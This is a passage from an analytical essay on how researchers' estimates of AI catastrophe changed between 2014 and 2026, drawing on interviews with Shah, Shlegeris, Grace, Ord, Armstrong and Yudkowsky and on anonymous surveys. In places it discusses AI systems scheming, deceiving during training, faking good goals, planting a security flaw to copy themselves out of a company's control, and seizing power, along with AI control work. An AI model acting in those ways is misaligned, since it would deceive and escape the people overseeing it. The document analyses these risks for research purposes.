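Another was that future systems would probably not divide neatly into an objective and a general intelligence that serves it. Shah thought the systems of 2019 looked more like collections of rules of thumb that had tended to earn reward in training. When Long asked why this would make AI safer, Shah said he didn't know that it would. It mostly lowered his confidence in the existing arguments for risk.

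Shah's optimism depended heavily on the speed of takeoff. He thought that if an AI went from below human level to far above any person in a week, people would be to it roughly as ants are to people. He put the chance of doom in that case at 70 percent, maybe more. He trusted this number even less than his others because he could not picture such a world.

### Shah's numbers in the formula

Shah did not say in the interview how likely he thought a jump was. Suppose that his 10 percent describes the gradual case, so that *b* = 0.10 and *a* = 0.70. With a 5 percent chance of a jump, the total is

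0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.13.

With an even chance of a jump, it is

0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.40.

This is an illustration, and Shah gave neither total. It shows how much his estimate depended on the premise that Christiano had attacked. Raising the chance of a jump by ten percentage points raises the chance of catastrophe by six. Someone who agreed with Shah about everything except takeoff could put the risk three times as high.

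Shah's later remarks support reading the 10 percent as his estimate for gradual takeoff only. In April 2020 he said that the estimate was conditional on gradual takeoff and that he kept forgetting to say so, mostly because he didn't know what probability to put on the alternative. If the 10 percent instead covered both cases, *q* could be at most about 0.14, since a jump alone would contribute 0.70 × *q*. That limit is consistent with the 5 percent chance he gave of a jump if AGI comes soon, but not with the 20 percent or more he gave if it comes later.

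### What his optimism rested on

About five months after the interview, Shah summarised it in his newsletter and said he had put the emphasis in the wrong place. Most of his optimism came from two general considerations. He expected warning signs that AI researchers would not ignore, and he thought the arguments for AI risk were not watertight. His specific disagreements, including the one about whether AI systems have separable objectives, mattered mainly as examples of how these considerations might play out.

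By Shah's own account, doubts like those in his essay on coherence, his best-known criticism, explain only a small part of his 10 percent estimate. His expectation of warning signs does depend on one of the classic premises, because a sudden jump would leave no time for them. Shah wrote that several of his reasons would be quite weak after a jump, and that his biggest disagreement with more pessimistic researchers was about how likely a jump is.

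None of this shows that his probability had fallen. Shah later recalled that he had believed the coherence argument for half a year, and that this was the main reason he wrote against it. But he gave no estimate of the risk from that period to compare with the 10 percent.

### The conversation with Shlegeris

In April 2020 Lucas Perry, host of an AI alignment podcast, brought Shah and Shlegeris together to review two years of research. They agreed about much of the classic argument. Shlegeris said he had been wrong to accept the inference from "rational agents maximise expected utility" to "rational agents seek power", but he still thought the early arguments for AI safety were pretty good overall. Shah thought the people who made those arguments probably had good reasons, but that their written arguments were often not very good.

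Both also expected goal-directed systems for other reasons. Shah thought that running a company or making policy probably required a system that pursues goals, because nobody knew another way to get such behaviour. Shlegeris added that developers who only wanted a good tool might still end up with an agent, because a training process that searches through many possible programs could produce one.

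Shah put 95 percent on a gradual takeoff if AGI arrived within a couple of decades, about 80 percent if it took three to five decades, and 65 or 70 percent if it took centuries. His estimate fell because a longer wait leaves more time for a new approach to replace the current one. When Shlegeris said he was surprised that it fell so far, Shah conceded that 80 percent might be right even for the distant future. Shah also said he was reporting only his own reasoning, and that five hours with someone from MIRI would predictably make him think a jump more likely.

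Shlegeris put the probability of gradual takeoff at about 70 percent, and said he might change his mind after another hour's thought. He found Christiano's reasoning persuasive and could see AI reaching transformative levels through more computing power and data alone. A sudden jump would require another approach to overtake that one. He thought this possible because the number of very able young people who had always wanted to work on AI had grown perhaps tenfold in a decade, and some problems may need such people to solve them.

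Before asking for these figures, Perry had asked for the probability of "AI-induced existential risk". Shah said 5 percent and Shlegeris said 50.

Shah said he had partly anchored his 5 percent on the 10 percent from the AI Impacts interview. The earlier figure assumed no work by longtermists and the new one included it, so he had not lowered his estimate. Another exchange is harder to reconcile with this explanation. When Perry asked whether the 5 percent would rise to 10 percent if takeoff were fast, Shah said yes, still assuming longtermist work, and added that he was pretty pessimistic about fast takeoff.

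Eight months earlier, Shah had put the risk in that case at 70 percent. Longtermist work could explain the difference only if it removed six sevenths of the danger in the world where he thought people would have the least time to act, but just half of it in the easier one. Ten percent also fits poorly with his description of himself as pretty pessimistic. Shah was probably agreeing loosely to a question that combined two conditions, and the 70 percent is the better guide to his view because he gave reasons for it.

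### Where the difference came from

Shlegeris said that takeoff was not an enormous crux for him, meaning that changing his mind about it would not greatly change his estimate. He cared more about whether researchers would develop competitive alignment techniques in time, which would let anybody build a safe system almost as easily as an unsafe one, so that nobody would gain much by building an unsafe one. He put the chance of this at about 30 percent. He thought things would probably be reasonably okay if the techniques existed, but otherwise he expected a very high chance of doom even if takeoff was gradual, because he did not trust people to coordinate.

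We can use these statements to fill in the formula for Shlegeris. He thought that after a fast takeoff only competitive techniques would save people, which makes *a* about 0.70. If his total is 0.50 and *q* is 0.30, then *b* must be about 0.41. This assumes that the techniques are equally likely in both cases and always work. The table compares these numbers with Shah's, and the last column shows how each man's total would change if he adopted the other's view of takeoff.

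| | *q* | *a* | *b* | P | P with the other's *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 13% | 28% |
| Shlegeris | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 50% | 43% |

The comparison is rough because Shah's row leaves out the effect of longtermist work and Shlegeris's includes it. On equal terms, Shah's numbers would be even lower. But if Shlegeris came to share Shah's confidence in gradual takeoff, his total would fall by only about 7 percentage points. They disagreed about what would happen without a jump, though they had nearly the same view of what would follow one.

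They did not differ much about the technical problem either. Shlegeris suspected that his 30 percent estimate for competitive techniques was higher than Shah's. Shah first said that 30 percent might be his own median, then that it seemed a bit high. So Shah was slightly more pessimistic than Shlegeris about the research, but far more optimistic about the outcome. If competitive techniques guaranteed safety and both men gave them a 30 percent chance, Shlegeris's overall estimate would imply a 71 percent chance of catastrophe without them, and Shah's about 7 percent.

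Shah also thought there was perhaps a 30 percent chance that the first thing people tried would work, with no real alignment problem to solve. Shlegeris thought there was almost surely a problem, but he saw this as part of the same disagreement about how hard alignment is.

Most of the gap, then, came from their expectations of other people. Shah thought that if the problem was real, failures in weaker systems would make it obvious, and almost nobody would go on calling it nonsense. Researchers would work on it, governments and companies would coordinate to some extent, and nobody would want to build a system that would kill them. He had also argued in his newsletter that a developer who goes slightly faster in a race gains a little more control over the future but adds to a risk of extinction that it shares, so each developer has reason to be careful. He would worry more if some developers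 still doubted the danger when powerful AI arrived, or if a small lead could bring decisive power.

Shlegeris asked for an example of the world handling a high-stakes problem well, and Shah offered biotechnology. In a later comment, Shah said he had put this badly. He did not think people were doing enough about biosecurity, but he found it striking that decades of research on dangerous pathogens, including weapons programmes, had not caused a catastrophic accident. The worst accident he knew of was an anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk that killed about 100 people. He granted that the pathogens might never have been capable of causing a catastrophe, in which case the lack of one would be weak evidence. He also said he would change his view significantly if COVID turned out to have come from a laboratory.

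They also disagreed about how much people can learn from weaker systems. Shah thought it was very valuable to test safety methods before the stakes are high. Shlegeris replied that some problems may not appear in an AI about as capable as a dog, and that some methods for controlling dogs do not work on people. If he is right, gradual takeoff offers less protection than Shah assumed, because years of practice on weaker systems would not prepare researchers for those problems.

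Shlegeris admired *Takeoff speeds*, agreed with most of it and had recently written a document arguing that gradual takeoff would still leave a fairly high probability of doom if nobody solved alignment. So a person can accept the criticism of discontinuous takeoff and still put the probability of catastrophe as high as 50 percent.

Shlegeris warned that he had changed his mind about many of the things the numbers depended on since he last wrote them down. In 2023 he put the probability of an AI coup, in which AI systems seize power, at 25 percent. The 2020 question was broader. It asked about existential risk from AI in general, which can also come from war, misuse or a gradual loss of control. The two figures alone don't show whether his estimate halved because the event was narrower, because he had become more optimistic, or both.

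### Repeating an earlier number

Perry asked Shah about the risk again in November 2021, in the Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* (2021). By then Shah was a research scientist at DeepMind. He gave a 5 percent probability of human extinction through a failure of intent alignment, meaning that an AI is not trying to do what its designers want, and 10 percent if longtermists did nothing. He called these his cached answers. He said he would probably arrive at something different if he sat down to make an estimate, but was too anchored on the old numbers to produce a new one on the spot.

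Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number the person already has in mind. Here the anchor was Shah's own earlier answer. He had mentioned it in April 2020 as well, so his numbers from 2020 and 2021 are closer to repetitions of his 2019 numbers than to independent estimates.

Shah's thinking had changed in the meantime. He told Perry that he had spent much of the past year on inner alignment, the problem that a system may behave well throughout its training and then competently pursue the wrong thing in a new situation. His example was an agent trained to collect a coin in a simple video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, ran to the right-hand end and stayed there. Shah had come to think the problem important, and we might expect a year's work on it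 to move his estimate up or down. He did not make a new estimate, so we can't tell from the unchanged 5 percent whether it did.

He did give one new estimate in 2021, for a world in which nobody tries to address such problems and companies release systems that already caused obvious harm in training. He put the chance of extinction there at perhaps 33 percent, or perhaps 70. The gap between these figures and 10 percent shows how much he relied on people outside the longtermist community to deal with the danger. An estimate of risk "without intervention" therefore depends on whose intervention it excludes.

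Shah told Perry that he disliked giving probabilities because the methods for producing them are arbitrary. He was more confident in saying that nobody knows that AI won't cause extinction, and he thought this was enough to justify safety work. He also firmly disagreed with people who put the chance of extinction without such work above 90 or 95 percent.

By 2023 Shah had stopped giving a single figure. In *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Wiblin asked how likely humanity was to benefit from AI rather than end up worse off. Shah set aside misuse and wider social risks, on which he said his opinions varied wildly from day to day. For misalignment, he said anything over 1 percent and under 50 percent seemed justifiable. He said his earlier answers had been more consistent because people asked so often that he simply repeated them.

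The range describes which estimates Shah found defensible, not which one he held, so its midpoint doesn't show that his own estimate had risen from 5 percent to 25. It does change how we should read the earlier 5 percent, because although he and Shlegeris seemed to be a factor of ten apart in 2020, three years later Shah regarded almost every estimate up to Shlegeris's as reasonable.

His view of takeoff had hardly moved. He still expected AI to improve continuously, with no single point at which everything changes, though he thought it would feel extremely fast. He offered a few mild reasons for hope. One was that people are intelligent without single-mindedly seeking power. Some medical students, for instance, would not guess on a multiple-choice exam even after a classmate showed them that guessing would raise their expected score. Another was that people sometimes coordinate on safety,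 as they have in aviation. He did not think either reason should change anyone's estimate much.

### The interview of December 2025

Shah next spoke to Wiblin on 4 December 2025, when he was head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. Play Podcasts lists the interview's release date as 2 June 2026. Wiblin sums up Shah's view of catastrophic misalignment as "plausible but unlikely".

Shah's two main reasons were those he had given in his newsletter almost six years before. According to the transcript from 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation behind the podcast, he had found no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default, though several arguments make it plausible. He also still expected people to see many of the problems in advance and do something about them. These repeated reasons are better evidence of a stable opinion than the repeated 5 percent, because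 Shah argued for them again in reply to Wiblin's objections.

One objection was that developers might accidentally train AI systems to deceive. Shah agreed that this could easily happen. But developers train systems on tasks that last a week or a month at most, so he thought the natural prediction was that a system would learn to cheat for a high score within that time. Taking over the world makes sense only for a system with much longer-term goals. He knew of no argument that ruled out short-term deception growing into such goals, but he did not expect it.

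He was unimpressed both by most reported cases of AI systems scheming against their developers, some of which looked to him like a model playing an incompetent villain from science fiction, and by the good behaviour of current systems. The dangers that first worried him begin when people can no longer follow a system's reasoning, and he thought AI had not reached that stage. He said he would change his mind a great deal if an audit caught an AI planting a security flaw so that it could copy itself out of the company's control.

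Although they still disagreed about the probability of catastrophe, Shah and Shlegeris had by then come to support much the same practical work. Shlegeris was working on AI control, which means monitoring and restricting AI systems that may be misaligned. Shah said Redwood Research's work on control was probably the most useful outside research for Google DeepMind, and he expected the company to rely on it to argue that its Gemini models were safe.

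Shah thought an intelligence explosion would probably happen eventually, but doubted it would be abrupt. He argued that progress should be expected to accelerate sharply only when AI has new ideas of its own, and so adds to the number of researchers, rather than helping existing researchers work faster, as the microscope did. The first AI systems able to do research unaided might cost more than the people they replaced, which would spread the change over years instead of months. He also cited a measure that combines many tests of AI ability into one score, which his team had developed with the research group Epoch. AI systems' scores rose in a nearly straight line when plotted against their release dates from 2020 onwards.

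Those judgements date from December 2025, although they were published later. In November 2026, Christiano said that the previous three to six months had been extremely alarming, but Shah had not seen the events of those months when he made his judgements.

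## Other researchers whose estimates can be compared over time

Many researchers gave their estimates in passing in books, talks and podcasts. In April 2020 Michael Aird, who worked for the research group Convergence Analysis, gathered every estimate of existential risk he could find into a public spreadsheet. AI Impacts later drew heavily on it for its own list, so the two lists are not independent.

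Aird (2020), in *Database of existential risk estimates*, gave several reasons to distrust the numbers he had collected. Many were little more than quick guesses, and it was often unclear what event the person had in mind. The people who make such estimates tend to be especially worried about existential risk, and they have usually seen one another's numbers. For years the best-known source had been an informal 2008 survey of only 13 people, whose median answer was a 5 percent chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Aird thought the survey's figures had influenced many people, including him in his choice of career, and he expected readers to rely on Toby Ord's new book in the same way.

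One danger is an information cascade, in which people partly copy earlier estimates and later readers mistake the copies for new evidence. If ten researchers say 10 percent because they have all read the same book, their estimates add little evidence beyond the book's. Aird hoped a wide range of estimates would make readers rely less on any one. He also put a blank copy of the spreadsheet at the top of his post so people could record their own estimates before seeing anyone else's.

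Some entries are loose guesses. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk, was fairly confident only that his estimate had two digits. He guessed between 33 and 50 percent because those were the two obvious numbers. Aird could not tell whether Tallinn meant AI alone or every existential risk.

Asking about a different event can also change a researcher's estimate more than a change of mind would. In Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on forecasting at OpenAI, put perhaps 20 percent on AI killing everyone and 70 percent on some sort of catastrophe.

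The table covers four people whose views are on record at more than one date and whose estimates have not come up so far.

| Person and date | Estimate | Event | Time limit and conditions | Stated reason for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, 2014 | 33–50% | Humanity does not survive AI | No time limit; assumes advanced AI | – |
| Armstrong, 2020 | 5–30% | AGI threatens humanity's survival or permanently curtails its potential | None stated | None on record |
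| Ord, 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | By 2120; allows for efforts to reduce the risk | – |
| Ord, 2024 | No new number | Same | Same | Developments in both directions |
| Grace, 2022 | 7% | "AI destroys the world" | None stated | – |
| Grace, 2023 | 19% | AI kills people or takes the long-term future from them | None stated | None; she had made a new calculation |
| Grace, after the 2023 talk | 15% | AI agents with bad goals get what they want | By 2040 | She raised one input because the total seemed too low |
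| Yudkowsky, 2022 | Near 100% | AGI kills everyone | None stated | No earlier number to compare |
| Yudkowsky, 2025 | No number, but similar certainty | Superhuman AI kills everyone | If anyone builds it with present methods | No clear change |

### Armstrong

Danaylov (2014), in *The future is going to be wonderful*, interviewed Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong first gave humanity a two in three chance of surviving AI. He then changed the chance of survival to 50 percent for an AI that was "actually superintelligent" and 60 percent for AI in general, and remarked that the number fluctuated a lot. His estimates of the chance of not surviving therefore ranged from 33 to 50 percent in a single conversation. In 2020 he put the probability that AI is an existential risk at roughly 5 to 30 percent, depending on how one phrases the problem.

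The midpoint of Armstrong's range fell from about 42 percent to about 18 percent. Apart from Garfinkel's, this is the clearest apparent drop during the years of the criticism.

The change in the event Armstrong was estimating does not explain why his estimate fell. In 2014 he was estimating whether humanity would survive. In 2020 he also counted a permanent loss of humanity's potential as a catastrophe, which makes a catastrophe at least as likely as under the 2014 definition. The probability that AI "is an existential risk", taken literally, should be higher still, though Aird assumed that Armstrong meant the probability of the catastrophe itself.

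Armstrong's 2014 figures were conditional on advanced AI being built, whereas his 2020 range may allow for the chance that it never is. This difference could explain the top of his new range but probably not the bottom. If he still believed in a 40 percent risk given AI, he could reach 30 percent by putting the chance of AI's arrival at 75 percent. To reach 5 percent he would have to put it at 12.5 percent, which is hard to believe of someone who had spent years on the subject.

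Aird also noticed the difference, and thought that either Armstrong had become somewhat more optimistic or at least one of the answers did not reflect a stable belief. Armstrong's remark about fluctuation and the consistency of his general position both support the second explanation. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Destroy Humanity?*, Armstrong (2015) compared the question to asking who will win the American election of 2040, to which the right answer is "I don't know", and argued that people should take the risk seriously unless they have clear evidence that there is none. His 2020 estimate comes from a talk titled *Is AI an existential threat? We don't know, and we should work on it*. The two estimates are also six years apart, and the criticism began only in the fourth year. Armstrong did not connect the lower range with any of the three premises, so it is weak evidence that the criticism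 influenced him.

### Ord

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a hundred years at 1 in 10. He told 80,000 Hours that this estimate combined a 50 percent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20 percent chance that they then lose control of their future.

Both numbers drew partly on other people's opinions. He noted that the 50 percent agreed with typical opinion among AI experts and with surveys of the public. For the 20 percent, he said that the people trying to align AI found the problem extremely difficult and were not very hopeful, so he could hardly be more than 80 percent confident of success. His estimate therefore includes the safety community's opinion, and members of that community who later relied on his book were partly relying on their own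 views.

Ord based his book's account of AI on Yudkowsky and Bostrom's scenario. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024, he said that this scenario no longer applied directly. When he was writing the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents that learned to win regardless of what their opponents did and knew nothing about human values. Language models had since replaced them, and these are not inherently agents. They had also been trained on a vast amount of human writing, including novels, which Ord described as almost entirely about people's actions towards one another and judgments of those actions. He concluded that the difficulty was now making an AI care about human values, rather than telling it about them. He also thought that progress might slow near human level, because the models learned from text that humans had written.

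Ord had thus come to doubt all three of the criticised premises, at least as descriptions of the AI systems of early 2024. He expected that people would be able to build powerful agents from language models, and they since have. Progress has also continued beyond the level of the training text.

Ord did not lower his estimate. The race between Microsoft and Google worried him greatly, and he thought their managers understood the dangers less well than the AI laboratories did. He was encouraged by the sudden interest of governments. He called the overall picture for AI "mixed", with no clear direction. New dangers seem to have replaced old ones in his estimate, but he did not say how much each development added or removed.

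His estimates are also too coarse to show a moderate change. He usually rounded them to the nearest power of ten, so any figure between about 3 and 32 percent would become 10 percent. His private estimate could have halved or doubled without changing the published one. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, quotes Ord's warning that the numbers show the right order of magnitude but are not precise.

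### Grace's objections

Grace had questioned the classic premises for years before she collected her doubts in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022). It divides the case into three claims: superhuman AI will be goal-directed, the outcomes it aims for will be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and it will be able to take control. She dated the list 31 August, and AI Impacts (2022) posted it in October.

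Her main objection to the claim about goals is that "goal-directed" covers very different things. A system that maximises a utility function has reason to seize everything useful. A system made of many reflexes, such as "if you are in the hallway, move north", might tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to do it. Companies may want the second kind, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules over staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

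She also doubts that incoherent systems will reliably become coherent. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices the conflict and decides to value oranges and pears equally, its preferences are still circular. Grace thinks such failed repairs are probably rarer than successful ones, but they show that pressure towards coherence doesn't guarantee coherence.

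She disputes the fragility of value, arguing that Yudkowsky's example of boredom removes a whole component of human values, whereas a trained system would more likely get many things slightly wrong. AI systems that generate faces almost never leave out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. People's values also differ, so an AI whose values fell within the human range might be no worse to have in charge than another person.

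Grace thinks the claim about control gives too much credit to individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age had less power than an ordinary person today, because people's power comes mostly from what others have discovered and shared. The Manhattan Project needed a hundred thousand people for several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. She also knew of no strong reason to expect AI's abilities to grow very fast around human level, and a feedback loop in which AI improves AI could be slow.

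Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. In an interview the same year, *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI* (2022), she put the chance that "AI destroys the world" at about 7 percent. Her main source of optimism was the possibility that the safety community was wrong about how bad the situation was.

### How the objections entered her calculation

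A few months later Grace gave a higher number. Grace (2023), in *Will AI end everything?*, tried to work out how much of the thinking done by future AI systems would serve bad goals. Each of her objections lowered an input:

- Since many systems might be tools or weak agents, she guessed that 28 percent of AI thinking would take place in agents.
- These agents would have to spend about half of it on work for people, leaving half for their own goals.
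- They would also gain control of about 20 percent of the thinking done by tools.
- Since value might not be very fragile, she guessed that only half of the agents' goals would be bad.

Together these guesses give

0.28 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.14,

which is the 14 percent she reported. If she had thought that all the agents' goals were bad, the share would have been 28 percent. If she had thought that all AI thinking took place in agents, but that half of their goals were bad, it would have been 25 percent. Doubting either premise roughly halves the share, and someone who accepted both would get 50 percent.

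This share is an average over possible futures, not a probability of catastrophe. Grace therefore built a model with varying inputs and added a guess about how much thinking would serve good futures. In 27 percent of the resulting worlds, more thinking served bad goals than good ones. She lowered this to 18 percent because AI systems with different bad goals would get in one another's way and people might keep the money and property. Adding other ways for AI to ruin the future brought her total to 19 percent. AI Impacts lists the 19 percent as the risk from agents with bad goals alone, but that scenario accounts for 18 percent in the talk.

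Grace's estimate rose from 7 percent to 19 percent around the time she published her objections, and the higher number already accounted for them. The higher estimate may cover a broader event, since in 2023 she was mostly interested in whether people would lose the long-term future, even if AI didn't kill them. She had also replaced a rough guess with a calculation. She didn't say that she had changed her mind about any premise.

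She deliberately ignored other people's estimates in the talk, partly to avoid an information cascade. This makes her 19 percent estimate more independent than most numbers in Aird's database. But she also said she had made up the inputs and might change the total the next day.

In a later interview, *AI Probability Trees*, Grace's sense of the right total affected one of her estimates. She gave a 50 percent chance that by 2040 AI tools could run a government department with a hundredth of the staff. In 70 percent of those worlds, AI agents would control most of the resources, and in 90 percent of those, they would achieve their goals. She first put the chance that the goals would be bad at 25 percent, but raised it to 50 because she felt the results were too low. After a small deduction for policies that might delay AI, the result is about 15 percent. With her original 25 percent, it would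 have been about 7 percent, the same as her guess in 2022.

If a person adjusts the probabilities of the premises until the total feels right, an objection to one premise may lead them to raise the probability of another, so the total may not fall.

The same interview shows that Grace's estimate depended little on a sudden jump. She put the chance of a very fast takeover at between 0.1 and 10 percent. If that did not happen, she saw perhaps an 80 percent chance that AI agents much smarter than people would end up with all the power, for example because companies that refused to use them could not compete. Even if a fast takeover were certain to succeed, ruling it out would lower her estimate of the chance that such agents take power by at most 2 percentage points.

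On the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, soon after the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, Grace said her 19 percent estimate should perhaps be higher, though she suspected that this might just be fear. Her calculation had assumed that people would try to make things go well, but their behavior on Twitter made her wonder whether some would cause destruction for entertainment. She also remembered how long it took people to wear good masks during the pandemic. Her view of AI systems themselves was, if anything, reassuring. She thought language models probably did not have goals, and that it would be hard for them to scheme in secret as long as they reasoned better aloud.

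Grace has kept making the case for the risk as well as the case against it. In *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*, Grace (2026) recommends a podcast that presents her argument for the risk.

### Yudkowsky

On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment but should still work to improve its tiny odds of survival. The date allowed readers to take the post as a joke, but in June he gave his reasons at length in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. AI Impacts records his probability that AGI kills everyone as about 1. It lists no earlier figure for him, so we can't tell whether his estimate had risen.

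He still expected rapid gains in ability. Some people, including Christiano and Shah, hoped to learn from weaker systems. He replied that many of the worst problems appear only in systems strong enough to be dangerous, and that several might appear together after a sharp gain. In his view, developers would have to get alignment right the first time they ran a system capable of killing everyone. Part of this reply holds even if ability grows smoothly, because at some point a system still becomes able to kill everyone, and safety methods that worked on its predecessors may fail there.

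He also still expected powerful systems to pursue goals, and argued that training a system towards a target does not make that target its goal. For example, evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people invented contraception. This argument is also a reply to Grace's comparison with faces, because an AI could know human values in detail without sharing them. Grace herself said that the possibility of an AI faking good goals during training was a pretty important argument, but that she did not understand it very well.

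The fragility of value matters less in Yudkowsky's 2022 essay than it did in 2009. He wrote that he would accept an AI with imperfect values if it performed some task large enough to end the danger and had a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought nobody knew how to build even that. He expected large errors in an AI's values, so critics who showed that small ones are harmless would not have changed his conclusion.

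Some of his reasons concerned people rather than AI. He saw no workable plan and thought a civilisation on course to survive would look very different from ours.

Three years later he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that building superhuman AI any time soon, with anything like present methods and understanding, "would be a death sentence". He began by explaining that people grow these systems more than they design them. His claim is conditional on somebody building such an AI, so the overall probability of catastrophe could be lower if governments might prevent it. Ord's 10 percent, by contrast, already includes the chance that nobody builds one.

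### Faster progress as a rival explanation

AI improved quickly after 2020, and many researchers came to expect advanced AI sooner. This could raise a person's estimate even if they agreed with every criticism of the classic argument.

An estimate with a time limit can rise simply because people expect advanced AI sooner. Ord's 10 percent is a 50 percent chance that AI more intelligent than humanity arrives within the century, multiplied by a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. If he became certain that such AI would arrive within the century, his estimate would double to 20 percent, although he would think the AI exactly as dangerous as before. Estimates that have no time limit, or are conditional on advanced AI, are not affected in this way, but they may still rise if people think that an earlier arrival leaves too little time for safety research.

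Impressive new systems can also simply frighten people. By 2023, Carlsmith had raised his own estimate from 5 percent to above 10 percent. That year he described noticing that he and others would try a new AI system, be impressed and become more worried about existential risk. If they had already expected AI to become this capable, the new system should not have surprised them. A consistent forecaster cannot expect their estimate to rise on average, because they would already have raised it.

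Grace is the only person in this section who clearly raised her estimate in these years, and she did not cite faster AI progress as a reason. She calculated a higher total in 2023, then leaned towards an even higher figure because of how people behave. Yudkowsky mostly gave the difficulty of alignment and the poor state of work on it as his reasons. Christiano's 2026 increase is the clearest case of faster progress raising an estimate, because he attributed it to the events of the previous few months.

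Grace's surveys of machine learning researchers provide a rough comparison with people outside the safety community. In 2022 she invited half of the researchers with papers at two leading conferences and asked about the alignment problem, as she had in 2016. The share who put its importance in the highest of five categories rose from 5 to 20 percent, and the share who thought it much harder than other problems rose from 9 to 26 percent. Few of them are likely to have followed the dispute about takeoff or coherence, so something else probably explains most of the rise, and AI's progress is an obvious candidate. But only about 15 percent of those she invited in 2022 replied, and the field had grown a lot in six years, so the people who answered may have been more worried to begin with.

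## Anonymous surveys of safety researchers in 2020 and 2021

Most of the estimates discussed so far come from people who chose to give a number in public, and they may not be typical of their colleagues. Two anonymous surveys, in August 2020 and May 2021, collected estimates from larger groups of safety researchers. The median estimate was 10 percent in the first survey and 30 percent on one of the two questions in the second, although the second survey covered a narrower set of catastrophes. Neither survey had been run before the criticism, so neither can show directly whether opinion had changed.

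### The survey of August 2020

By 2020, people had criticised Bostrom and Yudkowsky's scenario so much that Clarke, Carlier and Schuett thought it was no longer clear which kinds of AI catastrophe experts found most plausible. They sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, most of whom worked at about a dozen organisations, including MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Seventy-five (56 percent) replied. They were mainly asked how the risk divides among scenarios, but also how large the total risk was.

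The event was an existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This covers a takeover by AI systems, a war that would not have happened without AI, and a future in which people survive but use AI so badly that they permanently lose most of what they could have achieved. Read literally, it also covers a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved AI would have prevented if somebody had built one in time. One author confirmed that the definition was meant to include such cases, but guessed that few respondents had thought of them.

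| Existential catastrophe due to AI | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | 10% | 23% |
| Within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| If longtermists and their allies do no further work on AI | 25% | 32% |

In the first two rows the mean is more than twice the median, because a minority gave very high answers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, individual estimates ran from 0.1 percent to 100 percent.

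The last row covers a scenario in which people who identify with longtermism, effective altruism or the rationalist movement stop funding and doing this work, while everyone else carries on. The mean estimate with their work is about a quarter lower than without it, and the median is more than half lower. Shah had also halved his estimate to account for longtermist work. Many respondents were judging the value of their own careers, so they may have overestimated it.

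The same Astral Codex Ten post describes the 10 percent as the probability that unaligned AI will cause human extinction. The survey question was much broader, so a respondent who answered 10 percent might have put the probability of extinction by unaligned AI at 2 or 3 percent.

### The survey of May 2021

Nine months later Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, ran a much shorter survey. It reached about 117 people, and 44 of them (38 percent) replied (Bensinger 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*). He sent it directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives at OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, passed it on to colleagues who studied the long-term effects of AI.

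Both questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". They differed in the cause:

1. Humanity does not do enough technical AI safety research.
2. AI systems do not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

The first question is hard to interpret because, according to its note, respondents should compare our future with that of a world that puts an enormous effort into technical safety. In the note's example, ten thousand leading researchers, running as computer emulations of human brains, might work on the problem for the equivalent of 200 years before anyone builds advanced AI. The answers therefore measure how much of the risk respondents thought such an effort would remove.

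The median answer was 20 percent to the first question and 30 percent to the second, and the means were about 30 and 40 percent. Answers to both questions ranged from about 2 to 98 percent.

Most respondents gave a higher answer to the second question than to the first. One, who answered 26 and 66 percent, explained that developers might not use a solution to alignment even if researchers found one, that safe systems might always be less capable and so lose out to unsafe ones, or that alignment might have no solution. Five respondents gave a lower answer to the second question. One argued that a research effort on that scale could also prevent disasters caused by failures of coordination, which can happen even when AI systems do what people intend.

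Bensinger published the individual answers without names, so anyone can work out the results for each employer. This table is for the second question.

| Employer named by the respondent | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 35% | 43% |
| FHI | 10 | 27% | 15% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 21% | 26% |
| CHAI or Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% |
| All named employers except MIRI | 22 | 28% | 26% |
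| None named | 16 | 45% | 35% |
| **Everyone** | **43** | **40%** | **30%** |

The table leaves out one person, who gave a range of 10 to 90 percent instead of a single number. Nobody named DeepMind as an employer. MIRI's researchers gave much higher answers than the rest. The lowest of their five answers, 66 percent, was higher than any from the 22 people who named another employer.

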